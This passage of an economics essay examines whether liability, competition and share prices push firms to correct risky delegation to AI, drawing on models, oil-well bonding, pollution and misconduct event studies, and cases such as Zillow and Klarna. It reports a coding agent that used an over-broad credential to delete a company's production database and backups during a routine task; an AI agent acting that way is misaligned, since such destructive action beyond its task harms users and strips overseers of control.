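When outsiders are the victims, a firm can win business by cutting its costs but gains no customers by being safer, so liability matters much more. In the simplest models, competition does not push precautions below the efficient level as long as firms pay for the harm they do. Trout lists several conditions under which competition still makes precautions too weak, such as when rivals can copy a firm's safety research or when other kinds of research are more profitable. The few studies of pollution disagree about whether it is worse in more competitive industries.

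A single AI error can harm both a vendor's customers and outsiders. One of Trout's examples is a company that uses another firm's AI coding agent, which introduces a bug that shuts down a major technology platform. The company is the vendor's customer and can demand a discount or change vendors, but the people who depend on the platform may have no dealings with the vendor. Similarly, the bakery that lost its overdraft is the bank's customer but an outsider to the vendor that built the bank's model. That vendor will hear about the bakery's loss only if the bank has a reason to complain on the bakery's behalf.

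Customers also differ in how easily they can leave, which the two categories do not capture. A traveler who gets a wrong booking finds out at the airport and can use another service the next day. The bakery may have trouble finding another lender while it is short of cash, even if it learns what went wrong. Although the bakery is a customer, the bank's incentives toward it are close to those toward an outsider.

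### Two models of delegation from 2026

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to firms that deploy large numbers of AI agents. In their account, AI work gets cheaper as computing does, but checking it takes the time of experienced people, which stays scarce. Firms can therefore produce more and more work that they can't afford to check.

In their model, the danger comes from work that is both unchecked and contrary to what people wanted. The amount of such work, in slightly simplified symbols, is X = (1 – a)(1 – v)N, where N is the number of agents, v is the share of the work that the firm verifies, and a measures from 0 to 1 how closely the agents do what people intend. With 1,000 agents, a at 0.9 and half the work verified, X is 50, so the equivalent of 50 agents' labor goes to the wrong ends without anyone noticing.

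The firm chooses how many agents to deploy and how much to spend on checking. It expects to pay an amount ℓ for each unit of unverified work, X. Catalini and colleagues call ℓ the "priced liability wedge", and it equals the expected harm from one unit multiplied by s. Insurance requirements, legal enforcement, disclosure rules and damage to reputation all raise ℓ.

A firm that maximizes profit keeps adding checks until the last dollar spent on them saves a dollar of this expected cost. Suppose another $1 million of checking would raise the verified share from 50% to 60%. X would fall from 50 to 40, so the firm spends the money only if ℓ is above $100,000. As ℓ approaches zero, spending on checks falls to the lowest feasible level, and firms use agents even for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues regard this as the central market failure of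 an economy run on AI agents.

The model also implies that firms check more when they deploy more agents, since they have more to lose, but less when the agents are better aligned with what people want. A safer AI system can therefore lead a firm to cut its checks and lose some of the safety gain, which is sensible only if ℓ reflects the real harm.

All of this is theoretical, with no estimate of ℓ for any industry. The firm's calculation also omits business lost to rivals, so the model covers the payments company's 30% case but not the $12 million one. To make this calculation, the firm must also know the size of a risk that, by definition, nobody has checked.

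The second model, from *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026), concerns computer security. A company decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend defending it against hackers. More capable systems are more productive. But Choi studies companies whose controls have not kept up, so more capable systems also get wider access to data and more power to act, which makes a breach more damaging.

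For every $1 that a breach costs the company, it costs customers, partners and others a total of e dollars, so the company bears 1/(1 + e) of the harm to society. Choi compares the level of deployment a company would choose with the level a regulator would set if it could limit deployment but not control the company's spending on defense. Deployment is measured on an index, and every company in the comparison would choose 4 if breaches did no harm.

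| Industry | Outside harm per $1 of company loss (e) | Company's share | Company's choice | Regulator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | $0.30 | 77% | 2.62 | 2.26 |
| Industrial | $0.50 | 67% | 1.98 | 1.22 |
| Financial services | $1.00 | 50% | 1.84 | 0.26 |
| Healthcare | $1.50 | 40% | 1.00 | 0 |

The gap is modest for retailers and very wide for financial firms. These figures only illustrate how the model works. Choi ranked the industries' own losses using IBM's data on breach costs, but the values of e are only examples.

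Under Choi's formulas, the financial firm would deploy at a level of about 0.53 if it had to pay for the outside harm itself. That is twice what the regulator would allow, because the firm would also spend more on defense, which makes wider deployment safe enough to be worthwhile. A cap on deployment has to be stricter because it leaves the firm's defenses too weak.

The model also gives the optimists some support. When breaches are costly enough, a more capable system can lead a company to deploy less AI, because the extra damage outweighs the extra productivity. In Choi's example, a healthcare company that replaces an older system with one four times as capable would cut its deployment from 1.50 to 1.00, and its profit, in the model's units, would fall from 1.13 to 0.50. The financial firm's profit would fall only slightly, from 1.76 to 1.69, but both firms would do better to keep the old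 system.

Choi notes that this result leaves out competition, which could push a company to adopt the newer system even though it would earn more by waiting. Judging by the profit figures, the financial firm would switch early if keeping the old system lost it more than about 4% of its profit to competitors, while the healthcare company would have to lose more than half.

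## Why can self-correction fail even when the delegator pays?

The payments company in the last section holds back from delegating if it expects to pay for all the harm, because a 2% yearly chance of $1 billion in damage has an expected cost of $20 million a year, and delegating would save only $10 million. This assumes that the company has $1 billion to pay with, and that the people deciding feel the loss and can see when they were wrong. Often at least one of these is false.

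### Losses larger than the firm

Suppose the company has only $300 million in assets. A court can order it to pay $1 billion, but it can't lose more than it has. Its expected loss from delegating is then $6 million a year, so it delegates, just as it would if the law made it pay for only 30% of the harm.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and then spend too little on running it safely. In Shavell's model, firms with very few assets take no care, and care increases with assets. Firms that could not pay for all the harm they might cause also have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the payments company insured itself for the full $1 billion,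 70% of the premium would cover losses that it could otherwise leave to its victims.

The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it took too little care, than under strict liability, which makes it pay for any harm it causes. Under strict liability, the company in the last section would skip the $5 million of testing, because testing would lower its expected loss by only $4.8 million. Under a negligence rule that requires the testing, the company would test, because it would then owe nothing and save the full $6 million. But a court must then decide how much testing of an AI system was enough, which is hard while the methods are still changing.

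Oil and gas drilling is good evidence of the judgment-proof problem, because a small driller can easily owe more than it has. Plugging an old well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* shows that around 2000, two-fifths of Texas producers had annual revenue below about $86,000.

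In 2001 Texas passed a law that required producers to post bonds, a form of private insurance against environmental costs that they couldn't pay themselves. From March 2002, each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual license. The regulator had assigned the renewal months, and firms with different months had similar output and numbers of leases. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) therefore compares firms that already had to hold a bond with similar firms that did not yet need one.

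About 15% of established producers left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 9% the year before. The exit rate rose from 17% to 28% among the smallest fifth of firms and stayed at 7% among the largest fifth. Output from the smaller 80% of firms fell by about 5%, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

Environmental damage fell too. Orphan wells, which departing firms abandon without plugging, fell by 65% per lease. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 25%, and blowouts, or uncontrolled releases from wells, fell by 69% per active drilling rig. Measured against neighboring Louisiana, the fall in blowouts was 51%. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations by large drillers hardly changed, as one would expect if they had been able to pay all along.

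The environmental figures mostly compare Texas before and after the law, so they are less reliable than the output figures. Some of the improvement may also have come from scrutiny by insurers, who set premiums partly by a driller's safety record. Even so, a large effect among small firms and almost none among large ones is hard to explain without the judgment-proof problem.

A firm with ample assets can also escape liability by passing the risk to one with few. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states and found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to go to low-revenue firms. Five years after a sale, a well that had stopped producing was 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than one that had never been sold. Some sales make economic sense because a small firm with lower costs can keep an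 old well running, and the NBER summary reports that wells sold to small firms were more likely to stay in production. But the sales did not raise output overall. A company could similarly avoid liability for a risky AI system by running it through a thinly funded subsidiary or contractor.

The bonds did not permanently solve the problem either. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* (Cowan, 2026) puts the state's bill for plugging and cleaning up orphan wells at a record $202 million.

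Whether an AI developer can pay for the harm it causes depends on its size. Trout considered a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, and thought it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay. Many AI startups plausibly could not pay that much. Size probably matters in the same way for firms that use AI, since a company with thirty employees can now give an agent access to systems that thousands of people depend on.

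### Firms close to failure

Shavell's model counts only the assets a firm has today. But if the firm goes bankrupt, its owners also lose its future profits, which gives them another reason to avoid bankruptcy. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which this motive can increase or reduce safety, depending on what is most likely to bankrupt the firm.

If the main threat is a large liability, the survival motive makes the firm more careful, sometimes more careful than is efficient. Suppose the owners of the payments company expect future profits worth $250 million today, on top of its $300 million in assets. A disaster would cost them $550 million, so the expected loss from delegating is $11 million a year. That exceeds the $10 million saving, so the company doesn't delegate, even though it could never pay for all the damage.

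Low profits have the opposite effect. Suppose the company is struggling, and forgoing the savings would add 3 percentage points to its yearly chance of going out of business. That puts another $7.5 million of expected future profit at risk, so delegating is now worth $17.5 million and the company delegates. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, firms in this position take even less care than their limited assets alone would predict. Trout thinks this probably describes many AI startups, because they are spending their cash quickly and could lose their investors if they fall behind competitors, while a catastrophic liability is rare and uncertain.

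Studies of pollution support the point about low profits. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, followed roughly 350 American firms that went bankrupt and held permits to release pollutants into water. The rate at which they exceeded their permits rose by 50% as bankruptcy approached, then returned to its earlier level after they filed. Filing usually suspends debt payments, which frees cash for maintenance, although supervision by the bankruptcy court might also explain the improvement.

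Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, found that firms had more spills when their cash flow was low in the same year or earlier years. Spills were not linked to later cash flow, which suggests that the cash shortage came first. In two natural experiments, spills also rose after firms' finances suddenly worsened and fell after they improved. In preliminary work, Bellon and Boualam (2024), in *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling*, report that oil and gas firms pollute more intensively as they become more distressed. They interpret this as a gamble, since dirty methods save money now and firms may never be held liable.

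None of these studies is about software, but human review of an AI system's decisions is also a cost that a firm can cut without visible effect for some time.

### Managers who leave before the loss

A firm that can pay for a disaster may still delegate too early, because the managers who decide have different interests from the owners. Suppose the manager who approves the payments system receives 2% of the savings as a bonus, or $200,000 a year, and stays for four years. A disaster would cost the manager $2 million in lost earnings. At a risk of 2% a year, there is a 92% chance that no disaster happens before the manager leaves. The bonuses total $800,000 and the expected personal loss is about $155,000, so the manager gains from a decision that costs the company $10 million a year on average.

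Trout cites sociological research in which managers often resisted spending on safety when it conflicted with profit. One explanation is that managers stay in their jobs for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter, so nobody's career depends on preventing a very rare accident.

*Fueling Failure*, by the American advocacy group Public Citizen, lists ten chief executives of bankrupt oil and gas companies who each received more than $4 million. Nine of the ten largest cash payouts went to executives who have since left. The companies had bought $281 million in cleanup bonds against environmental liabilities that they estimated at $1.6 billion. This shows that a company's failure need not ruin the people who ran it, though it doesn't prove that the executives neglected the wells because of how they were paid.

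Managers also worry about how a mistake will look. In a 1990 model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, employers can't observe a manager's ability directly, so they judge it partly by comparing the manager's choices with those of other managers. Able managers tend to receive the same information and therefore make the same mistakes. Failing alone makes a manager look incompetent, whereas failing along with everyone else can be blamed on bad luck. Managers who care about their reputations can then rationally ignore their own doubts and copy the others.

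A manager who privately thinks an AI system is unreliable may approve it because three competitors already use it. If it fails at all four firms, the manager gets little blame, but a manager who refuses it while competitors prosper looks timid. Such herding can also delay a good delegation when no competitor has tried it. It weakens the link between what the firm loses and what the manager loses, especially when many firms make the same error.

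### When disasters are rare

Competition removes bad practices only after they have caused losses. Suppose 100 companies like the payments company delegate, and each is rich enough to pay for a disaster in full. Each has a 98% chance of avoiding a disaster in any year, so after ten years about 82 have had none (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82). Each of those 82 is $100 million better off than if it had not delegated. Disasters at the other 18 cost so much that the average across all 100 companies is a loss of $100 million, but anyone who looks at a typical company will conclude that delegating pays.

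It would take about 35 years for half of the reckless companies to have a disaster. In the meantime, the lucky ones can use their savings to cut prices or buy careful competitors, and others will copy them.

A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Delegation becomes worthwhile for society when the yearly risk of disaster falls below 1%. Showing this with 95% confidence from experience alone would take about 300 years of operation without a disaster. A hundred companies could collect that evidence in three years, but only if they shared their records and all ran the same system throughout, because experience with one model is only partial evidence about the next.

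Firms soon notice errors that happen often, such as a thousand small mistakes a year. Trout observes that AI developers have a strong commercial reason to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, because they put customers off. Working to prevent a rare catastrophe brings no comparable advantage. Competition may therefore make AI systems visibly more reliable in everyday use while doing little about their worst failures, and this everyday reliability encourages firms to delegate more.

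People also judge very small probabilities poorly. In the psychological research that Trout reviews, they tend either to exaggerate them greatly or to treat them as zero, and managers do much the same. Older firms in industries that have already had catastrophes handle such risks better.

### Results that nobody can check

A firm may be unable to recognize a loss it bears even when the loss is neither rare nor small. Suppose a drug company lets an AI system choose which compounds to develop. When its scientists chose them, 10% reached the market, and each success was worth $1 billion. Only 8% of the system's choices succeed. Over 20 projects, the company can expect 1.6 successes instead of 2, so the delegation costs it $400 million on average.

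The company pays all of that and will probably never know that the AI system chose less well than its scientists would have. Trials take years, and some bad luck is normal. The chance that twenty projects in a row would all fail is 12% with the scientists choosing and 19% with the AI system, so even that outcome would be weak evidence of which was choosing. By the usual statistical standards, the company would need about 3,200 projects chosen each way to detect the difference reliably.

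Corporate strategy is harder still, because a firm enters a given market once and never learns what would have happened otherwise. Managers therefore judge the system by what they can see at the time, such as whether its reasoning sounds convincing. A system can learn to sound much more convincing without making better choices.

Firms can shorten the wait. The drug company could divide its projects at random between the system and the scientists, and compare how many pass the first safety trials. This helps if early results predict later ones. The comparison also leaves half the decisions with people for several years, which a company in a hurry may be unwilling to do.

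### Expecting a rescue

Suppose the payments company can pay the full $1 billion, but its owners think there is a 60% chance that the state would cover the bill to keep payments running. Their expected loss falls from $20 million a year to $8 million, so the company delegates. Trout calls this charity hazard. Governments can't credibly promise to let an essential industry collapse or to leave disaster victims without help, and they often charge nothing for this protection.

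Even without a bailout, a government can move part of the cost to taxpayers by paying for the emergency response, compensating victims, or giving a damaged company cheap loans and contracts. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in 2010, the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services and money, though Trout's brief look at the case suggests that they eventually paid for most of this help.

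AI companies could expect a rescue only if a disaster were big enough to force the government to act and the government considered the industry too important to lose. Trout believes the second condition is becoming more likely, as American administrations of both parties increasingly treat AI as critical to the economy and national security. But an AI disaster might instead provoke harsh regulation, and a company that expects this has more reason to be careful. Knight Capital, a stockbroker whose customers could go elsewhere, asked regulators for relief and didn't get it. A payments network or a leading AI developer would have a stronger case.

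### What firms learn from other firms' disasters

Firms can learn from other firms' disasters. Studies of learning from accidents in several industries have found moderately encouraging results.

Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin's 2007 study of American freight railroads found that how much a railroad learned from other railroads' accidents depended on its own accident rate. A railroad learned mainly from its own experience when its rate was close to the level it aimed for, and more from other railroads when its rate was far from that level. A firm that is satisfied with its record may therefore learn the least from other firms' accidents.

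In their 2002 study of American airlines, Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan found that accidents and incidents with varied causes led to larger safety improvements than ones with similar causes. Varied causes push a firm to look beyond pilot error. The effect held mainly for specialist airlines, while airlines with a broader business learned more from the experience of others.

In a 2010 study of orbital rocket launches, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found that organizations learned more from failures than from successes and retained the lessons of failure longer. This helps organizations correct themselves after a disaster, but the 82 companies in the earlier example have ten years of success to learn from, so they would probably learn less.

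Failures in these industries are also unusually public. Everyone can see that a rocket has exploded, and independent investigators publish the causes of plane crashes. An AI system's bad decision may never become known outside the firm, which has good reasons to settle with the victim quietly. Even when a failure is public, other firms can miss the lesson, as Goldman Sachs did in the year after Knight's collapse.

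American nuclear power is an impressive example of an industry learning from one firm's accident. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant operators realized that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice. According to Trout, it mostly relies on peer pressure, but operators must belong to it to get coverage from the industry's mutual insurer, and its inspections affect their premiums. It once forced out a plant owner's two top executives by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator.

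The operators were less keen on learning in public. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out, and other operators pressed them to settle. The industry already had a financial reason to cooperate before the accident. Since 1975, federal law had required every operator to contribute if the damages from a major accident at any plant exceeded that plant's own insurance. But they would owe the money only after an accident, and they did not set up the institute until one had happened.

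## Do markets punish firms for their errors, and whose losses count?

Few industries inspect their own members as American nuclear operators do. In other industries, a careless firm's main worry, apart from the law, is that customers will leave and investors will sell. If only people who deal with the firm can punish it this way, its market value should fall by more than the legal penalty when it harms customers or investors, but by no more than the penalty when it harms outsiders. Economists have tested both predictions on financial misconduct and pollution. The results mostly support them, though the best study is small and none of the research is about AI.

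### How to measure a lost reputation

An event study compares how a firm's shares moved around an announcement with how they would be expected to move given the market as a whole. Suppose a bank's shares usually move 1.2% for every 1% the market moves. On the day a regulator fines the bank, the market falls 0.5%, so the shares should fall 0.6%. If they fall 3.6%, the other 3% is the abnormal return, which is a loss of £300 million for a bank worth £10 billion.

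Part of that loss is money the bank has to pay out. If it has to pay a £20 million fine and £30 million in compensation, £250 million of the loss remains. Economists call this remainder the reputational loss. They interpret it as the value of the business the firm will lose, or will have to do on worse terms, because people trust it less. But it can also include other losses, such as the cost of lawsuits that investors expect, or profit from a practice the firm now has to stop.

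The method works best when all the news about a case comes out at once. News of an American case tends to come out over several years, with separate reports of an investigation, a charge, a settlement and private lawsuits. In the 2000s, British regulators usually said nothing until they had finished a case, then announced the misconduct and the payment together. Investors rarely sued afterwards. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) takes advantage of this by studying British cases.

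### British financial misconduct

Armour, Mayer and Polo began with all 341 enforcement announcements by the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange between January 2001 and January 2011. Only 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped 43 of these because the news had leaked, the amount of compensation was unclear, the firm had changed owners, or other news about it came out at the same time.

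In 26 of the remaining 40 cases, the firm had harmed its customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable financial products or by telling shareholders important news too late. In the other 14, it had harmed outsiders through market manipulation, failures to report trades or weak checks against money laundering. The figures below are averages, as percentages of the firm's market value.

| | Customers or investors harmed | Outsiders harmed |
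|---|---|---|
| Cases | 26 | 14 |
| Abnormal return over three days | –2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0% |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None |

At these averages, a £10 billion firm that harmed customers or investors would pay £31 million and lose £262 million in market value. One that harmed outsiders would pay a £19 million fine, and any fall in its share price would be indistinguishable from chance. The firms that harmed outsiders paid larger fines on average, so smaller penalties can't explain the difference.

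According to the paper's abstract, reputational losses are nearly nine times the fines. That ratio covers all 40 cases and excludes compensation. Reputational losses are about five times fines and compensation combined.

When the victims were customers or investors, the market's penalty looks large enough to deter misconduct. The firms lost about 15 times as much in market value as they paid in compensation. If compensation measured the harm accurately, a firm with at least a 7% chance of getting caught would expect to lose at least as much as the harm it caused. Compensation probably understates the harm, especially to investors, so the real threshold is likely higher. In the outsider cases, firms paid no compensation, and the fine was their only cost.

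Armour and colleagues also checked whether share prices fell only because firms lost the profits from the forbidden activity. If so, prices should have fallen further after mis-selling, which raises a firm's profits, than after the loss of customers' confidential data, which does not, but they didn't. In a comparison that controlled for each firm's size, sector, payment and announcement date, share prices still fell 1.5 percentage points more when firms harmed customers or investors than when they harmed outsiders.

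The result is less precise with messier data. When Armour and colleagues put back most of the cases they had excluded, bringing the total to 80, the average fall after harm to customers or investors shrank to 1.32% and was still significant in only one of their two statistical tests. The figure for harm to outsiders stayed close to zero.

A more serious problem is that investors may have reacted little to the 14 outsider cases because the harm was slight, not because it fell on outsiders. Seven of the cases were failures to report transactions, which leave a regulator with bad data but rarely have an identifiable victim. The larger fines partly answer this objection, since they suggest that regulators took these cases seriously. Fourteen firms is also a small group, and given the spread of their results, a true average fall of about 2% remains possible. Still, the difference between the two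 groups is statistically significant.

The study also treats customers and investors as one group, so it can't show how much of the penalty came from each. This matters for AI because an investor who receives late news and a customer whom an AI system has misjudged have very different chances of discovering the error.

In a column for VoxEU, Armour and colleagues concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are third parties, because the market then adds no penalty beyond the fine. They thought the large penalties on banks for rigging interest-rate benchmarks and currency markets showed that regulators had begun to recognize this.

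### Pollution and plane crashes

Pollution is a better test of harm to outsiders, because the damage is often serious and the victims are real people. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) gives the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. Fishermen downstream lose their catch, but they don't buy electroplating, and the company's customers have no reason to leave because the plating is as good as before.

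One study examined 283 cases from 1980 to 1991 in which *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a listed American company had violated environmental rules or been accused of doing so. Shares fell by an average of 1.58% on the first report of an allegation, and by 1.92% when that report said the company had been charged or sued. The average fine or damage award was $9.43 million, but the median was only $600,000. Cleanup or compliance cost an average of about $60 million, but the median was only $8 million.

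Shareholders lost money when their companies polluted, but the losses were about the size of the legal penalties, so little or none of that money was lost because of damage to the companies' reputations.

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005), a larger version of the study, reached the same conclusion. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, it covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, with data on fines for 148 of them. Legal penalties averaged 2.26% of a company's market value, while the average loss in share value was only 0.62%. Investors may have expected some of the penalty before the first report, or doubted at that stage that the company would have to pay it.

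That gap makes the reputational loss hard to measure, because subtracting the penalty from the fall in share value gives a negative number. When Karpoff and colleagues excluded cases that first became public at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the fall, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Share prices fell further when the eventual fine or damage award was larger. The type of harm and the cost of the cleanup made no clear difference.

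Fraud is very different. Lott, Karpoff and Rankine describe earlier work in which lost reputation made up over 90% of the cost to firms that had defrauded private parties such as customers and suppliers. People who have been cheated stop buying or ask for payment in advance.

Pollution could hurt a firm even if no court penalizes it. Customers might boycott it, and a waste company with a bad record might have more trouble finding a town that will accept its next incinerator. Both happen, but if they were common and costly, they should have shown up in the share prices. The 2005 data end before social media, so reputation might matter more now.

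Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, tested this by repeating the study. They confirmed the original results, then examined more recent violations and again found no significant reputational loss on average. Share prices fell by less than before. Legal penalties had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' market values, which may be why investors reacted less. A large company can therefore pay a bigger fine than its predecessors did with little reaction from shareholders. This doesn't prove that the law deters less, because deterrence depends on how the penalty compares with the gain from polluting and on the chance of getting caught.

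The market's reaction also seems to depend on who was at fault. *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, a 1989 paper on airline crashes by Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney, found that an airline's shares fell significantly when the crash was its own fault but not when it wasn't. Part of the fall reflected higher insurance costs, and the rest was consistent with passengers avoiding the airline.

This is encouraging for market discipline, because a firm gains little from caution if investors punish bad luck as harshly as carelessness. But most AI errors are not officially investigated the way plane crashes are, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the owner should never have trusted the system or a good system made a rare mistake.

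### What share prices show about AI

The research closest to the question is thin. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) examined five American financial firms and found an average abnormal return of –21.04% after AI incidents, eight times the fall in the British customer and investor cases. With five firms, one bad case can produce most of the average, and the sample is too small to compare harm to customers with harm to outsiders. The rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days, so investors seem to have treated the incidents as problems of the firms involved.

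Investors may also penalize a firm before anything has gone wrong. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, looked at American share prices around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made many investors think about AI's risks for the first time. They measured how well each firm managed such risks by its environmental, social and governance ratings from before the release. They left out technology firms so that the results would reflect the use of AI and not its development, and they adjusted for how much each firm stood to gain from AI.

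Over about two weeks, the worst-rated fifth of firms lost 2.9% relative to what the market's movement would predict, and the best-rated fifth gained about 1%. The effect was stronger among firms more exposed to AI and came from the social part of the ratings, particularly privacy and data security. Analysts did not change their earnings forecasts, but options that pay out if a poorly rated firm's share price falls sharply became more expensive. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors had started to demand a higher return for the risk of an AI disaster.

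When investors require a higher return, a firm pays more to raise money, which gives it a reason to manage the risk, but the incentive is weak. In 2023 and 2024, a strategy of buying poorly rated firms with high AI exposure and betting against well-rated ones returned about 55%. Shareholders who kept their stakes in the poorly rated firms did well. Investors would also price in only the disasters they expect to cost the firm money, so harm that falls only on others would not affect its share price.

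Companies' own risk disclosures suggest which harms those are. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents since 2016 and more than 18,000 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare filings from before and after the incident.

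The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but for only 2% of incidents involving damage to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Alphabet, for example, had warned in its filings of the kind of harm involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not of the kind involved when changes to its search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

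This is only indirect evidence about who the victims were, because a system failure can hurt outsiders as well as customers. The 67% also makes the companies look better than they should, since nearly half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI. But the gap is so wide that counting differently would probably not remove it. Allmendinger and colleagues explain that some victims of discrimination and privacy violations can hold a company to account, but no one person is in a position to do so when harm is spread over a whole society.

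Companies also reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves, and they revised their risk disclosures afterward in only 1% of cases. Investors therefore learn about AI errors mainly from journalists, victims and courts. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a finding by Jiang and colleagues that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had disclosed the risk beforehand. They leave linking their own incidents to share prices for future work. Researchers could then repeat the British comparison between customers and outsiders for AI, with far more than 14 outsider cases.

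### Did firms that paid for AI errors pull back?

A falling share price corrects a bad delegation only if the firm then changes something. The known cases are a skewed sample of how firms respond. A listed company has to explain a large loss, whereas a private one can switch off a disappointing system without telling anyone. Reporters also prefer stories about companies that replaced people with AI and regretted it to stories about firms that pressed on after an error. Databases of AI failures have the same problem. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) acknowledges it in the AI Incident Database, whose editors collect cases from the media. Alfi and Cone (2026), in *Mapping the unknown*, point out that nobody tracks the cost of AI incidents consistently, so there is no total to compare the known cases with.

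The American property website Zillow is a clear example of a firm that lost money through its own error and stopped. From 2018 it bought homes directly from their owners, made light repairs and resold them. Staff still inspected the homes, but the business depended on software to forecast what each would sell for several months later.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. That November it wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it expected to sell them for. It also announced that it would close its home-buying program and cut a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices had proved much harder to forecast than the company had expected. The shares fell about 25% the next day, a loss of roughly $5 billion in market value.

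That fall was many times the write-down, but little of it was a reputational loss in the British study's sense. Zillow had promised investors a large new business, and they no longer expected the profits from it. Customers had no reason to leave, since homeowners who sold to Zillow at too high a price gained from its error, much as other traders gained from Knight's.

The market corrected Zillow quickly because houses sell within months and every sale shows whether the forecast was right. Opendoor and Offerpad, which ran similar programs, kept buying homes. Redfin closed its own program a year later, after the housing market had cooled. Zillow's rivals may have forecast prices better or been more careful about how many homes they bought. If so, Zillow's mistake was expanding before its forecasts were good enough, and its rivals were right not to quit when it did.

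The evidence from customer service is weaker. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the first month, doing the work of 700 people, and would add $40 million to that year's profit. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was hiring people again so customers could always reach a person.

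Klarna kept the assistant, though many reports treated the change as a reversal. By late 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 people. It had dropped the idea that almost nobody would need a human agent. For up to fifteen months, the poorer service had wasted customers' time and left problems unsolved. Klarna never said how many customers it had lost, so we cannot tell whether it acted because customers were leaving or because it wanted to advertise better service.

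Competition seems to have played no part in the Commonwealth Bank of Australia's reversal of its AI-related job cuts. In July 2025 the bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it credited with reducing calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the bank to the national workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were rising and that the bank was paying overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank apologized and said the jobs were not redundant.

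The correction took about a month, faster than at Klarna or Zillow. But the cost of some overtime is negligible for a bank that earns about A$10 billion a year, and callers who waited longer were unlikely to move their mortgages because of it. The staff noticed the mistake first and could challenge it through a union and a tribunal. The bank restored the jobs and kept the voice bot.

Errors by AI agents can show up much faster. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental firms with the software they use to run their businesses. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was working on a routine task when it found a credential that let it delete the company's data from its hosting service, and the deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the backups, which were stored in the same place.

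Nobody had decided to let the agent delete the database, but it could because the credential allowed far more than the task required and the hosting service did not ask for confirmation. A firm can therefore delegate more than it means to, and any estimate of the expected harm will leave out powers the firm doesn't know it has handed over.

PocketOS noticed the deletion at once and had every reason to care, but others were harmed too. Rental firms lost access to their bookings while customers were arriving to collect cars. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data and changed its system so that such deletions no longer take effect immediately. The change also protects Railway's other customers, and a supplier that wants to keep its customers has good reason to make such changes.

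A repair at one supplier does not show whether the wider industry has learned. The AI Incident Database's (2026) review of February to April lists seven incidents in which AI agents or coding tools caused failures in file systems, cloud services, production databases and similar systems. These publicized failures could mean that firms are ignoring each other's mistakes, or only that many more firms now use agents.

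## What happens when identifiable outsiders bear the errors?

PocketOS noticed its error at once because it had lost its own data. A welfare agency that wrongly bills someone for $2,000 loses nothing at first, and if the person pays, the agency records the money as recovered. The agency's share of the harm in the earlier formula is then negative, so each such error makes the delegation look more profitable.

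Three governments ran systems with this flaw in the 2010s. These cases help show how long errors can last when the people harmed have no other agency to go to. They are a poor guide to how accurate today's AI is, because the software consisted largely of fixed rules and simple statistics.

### Debts that counted as savings

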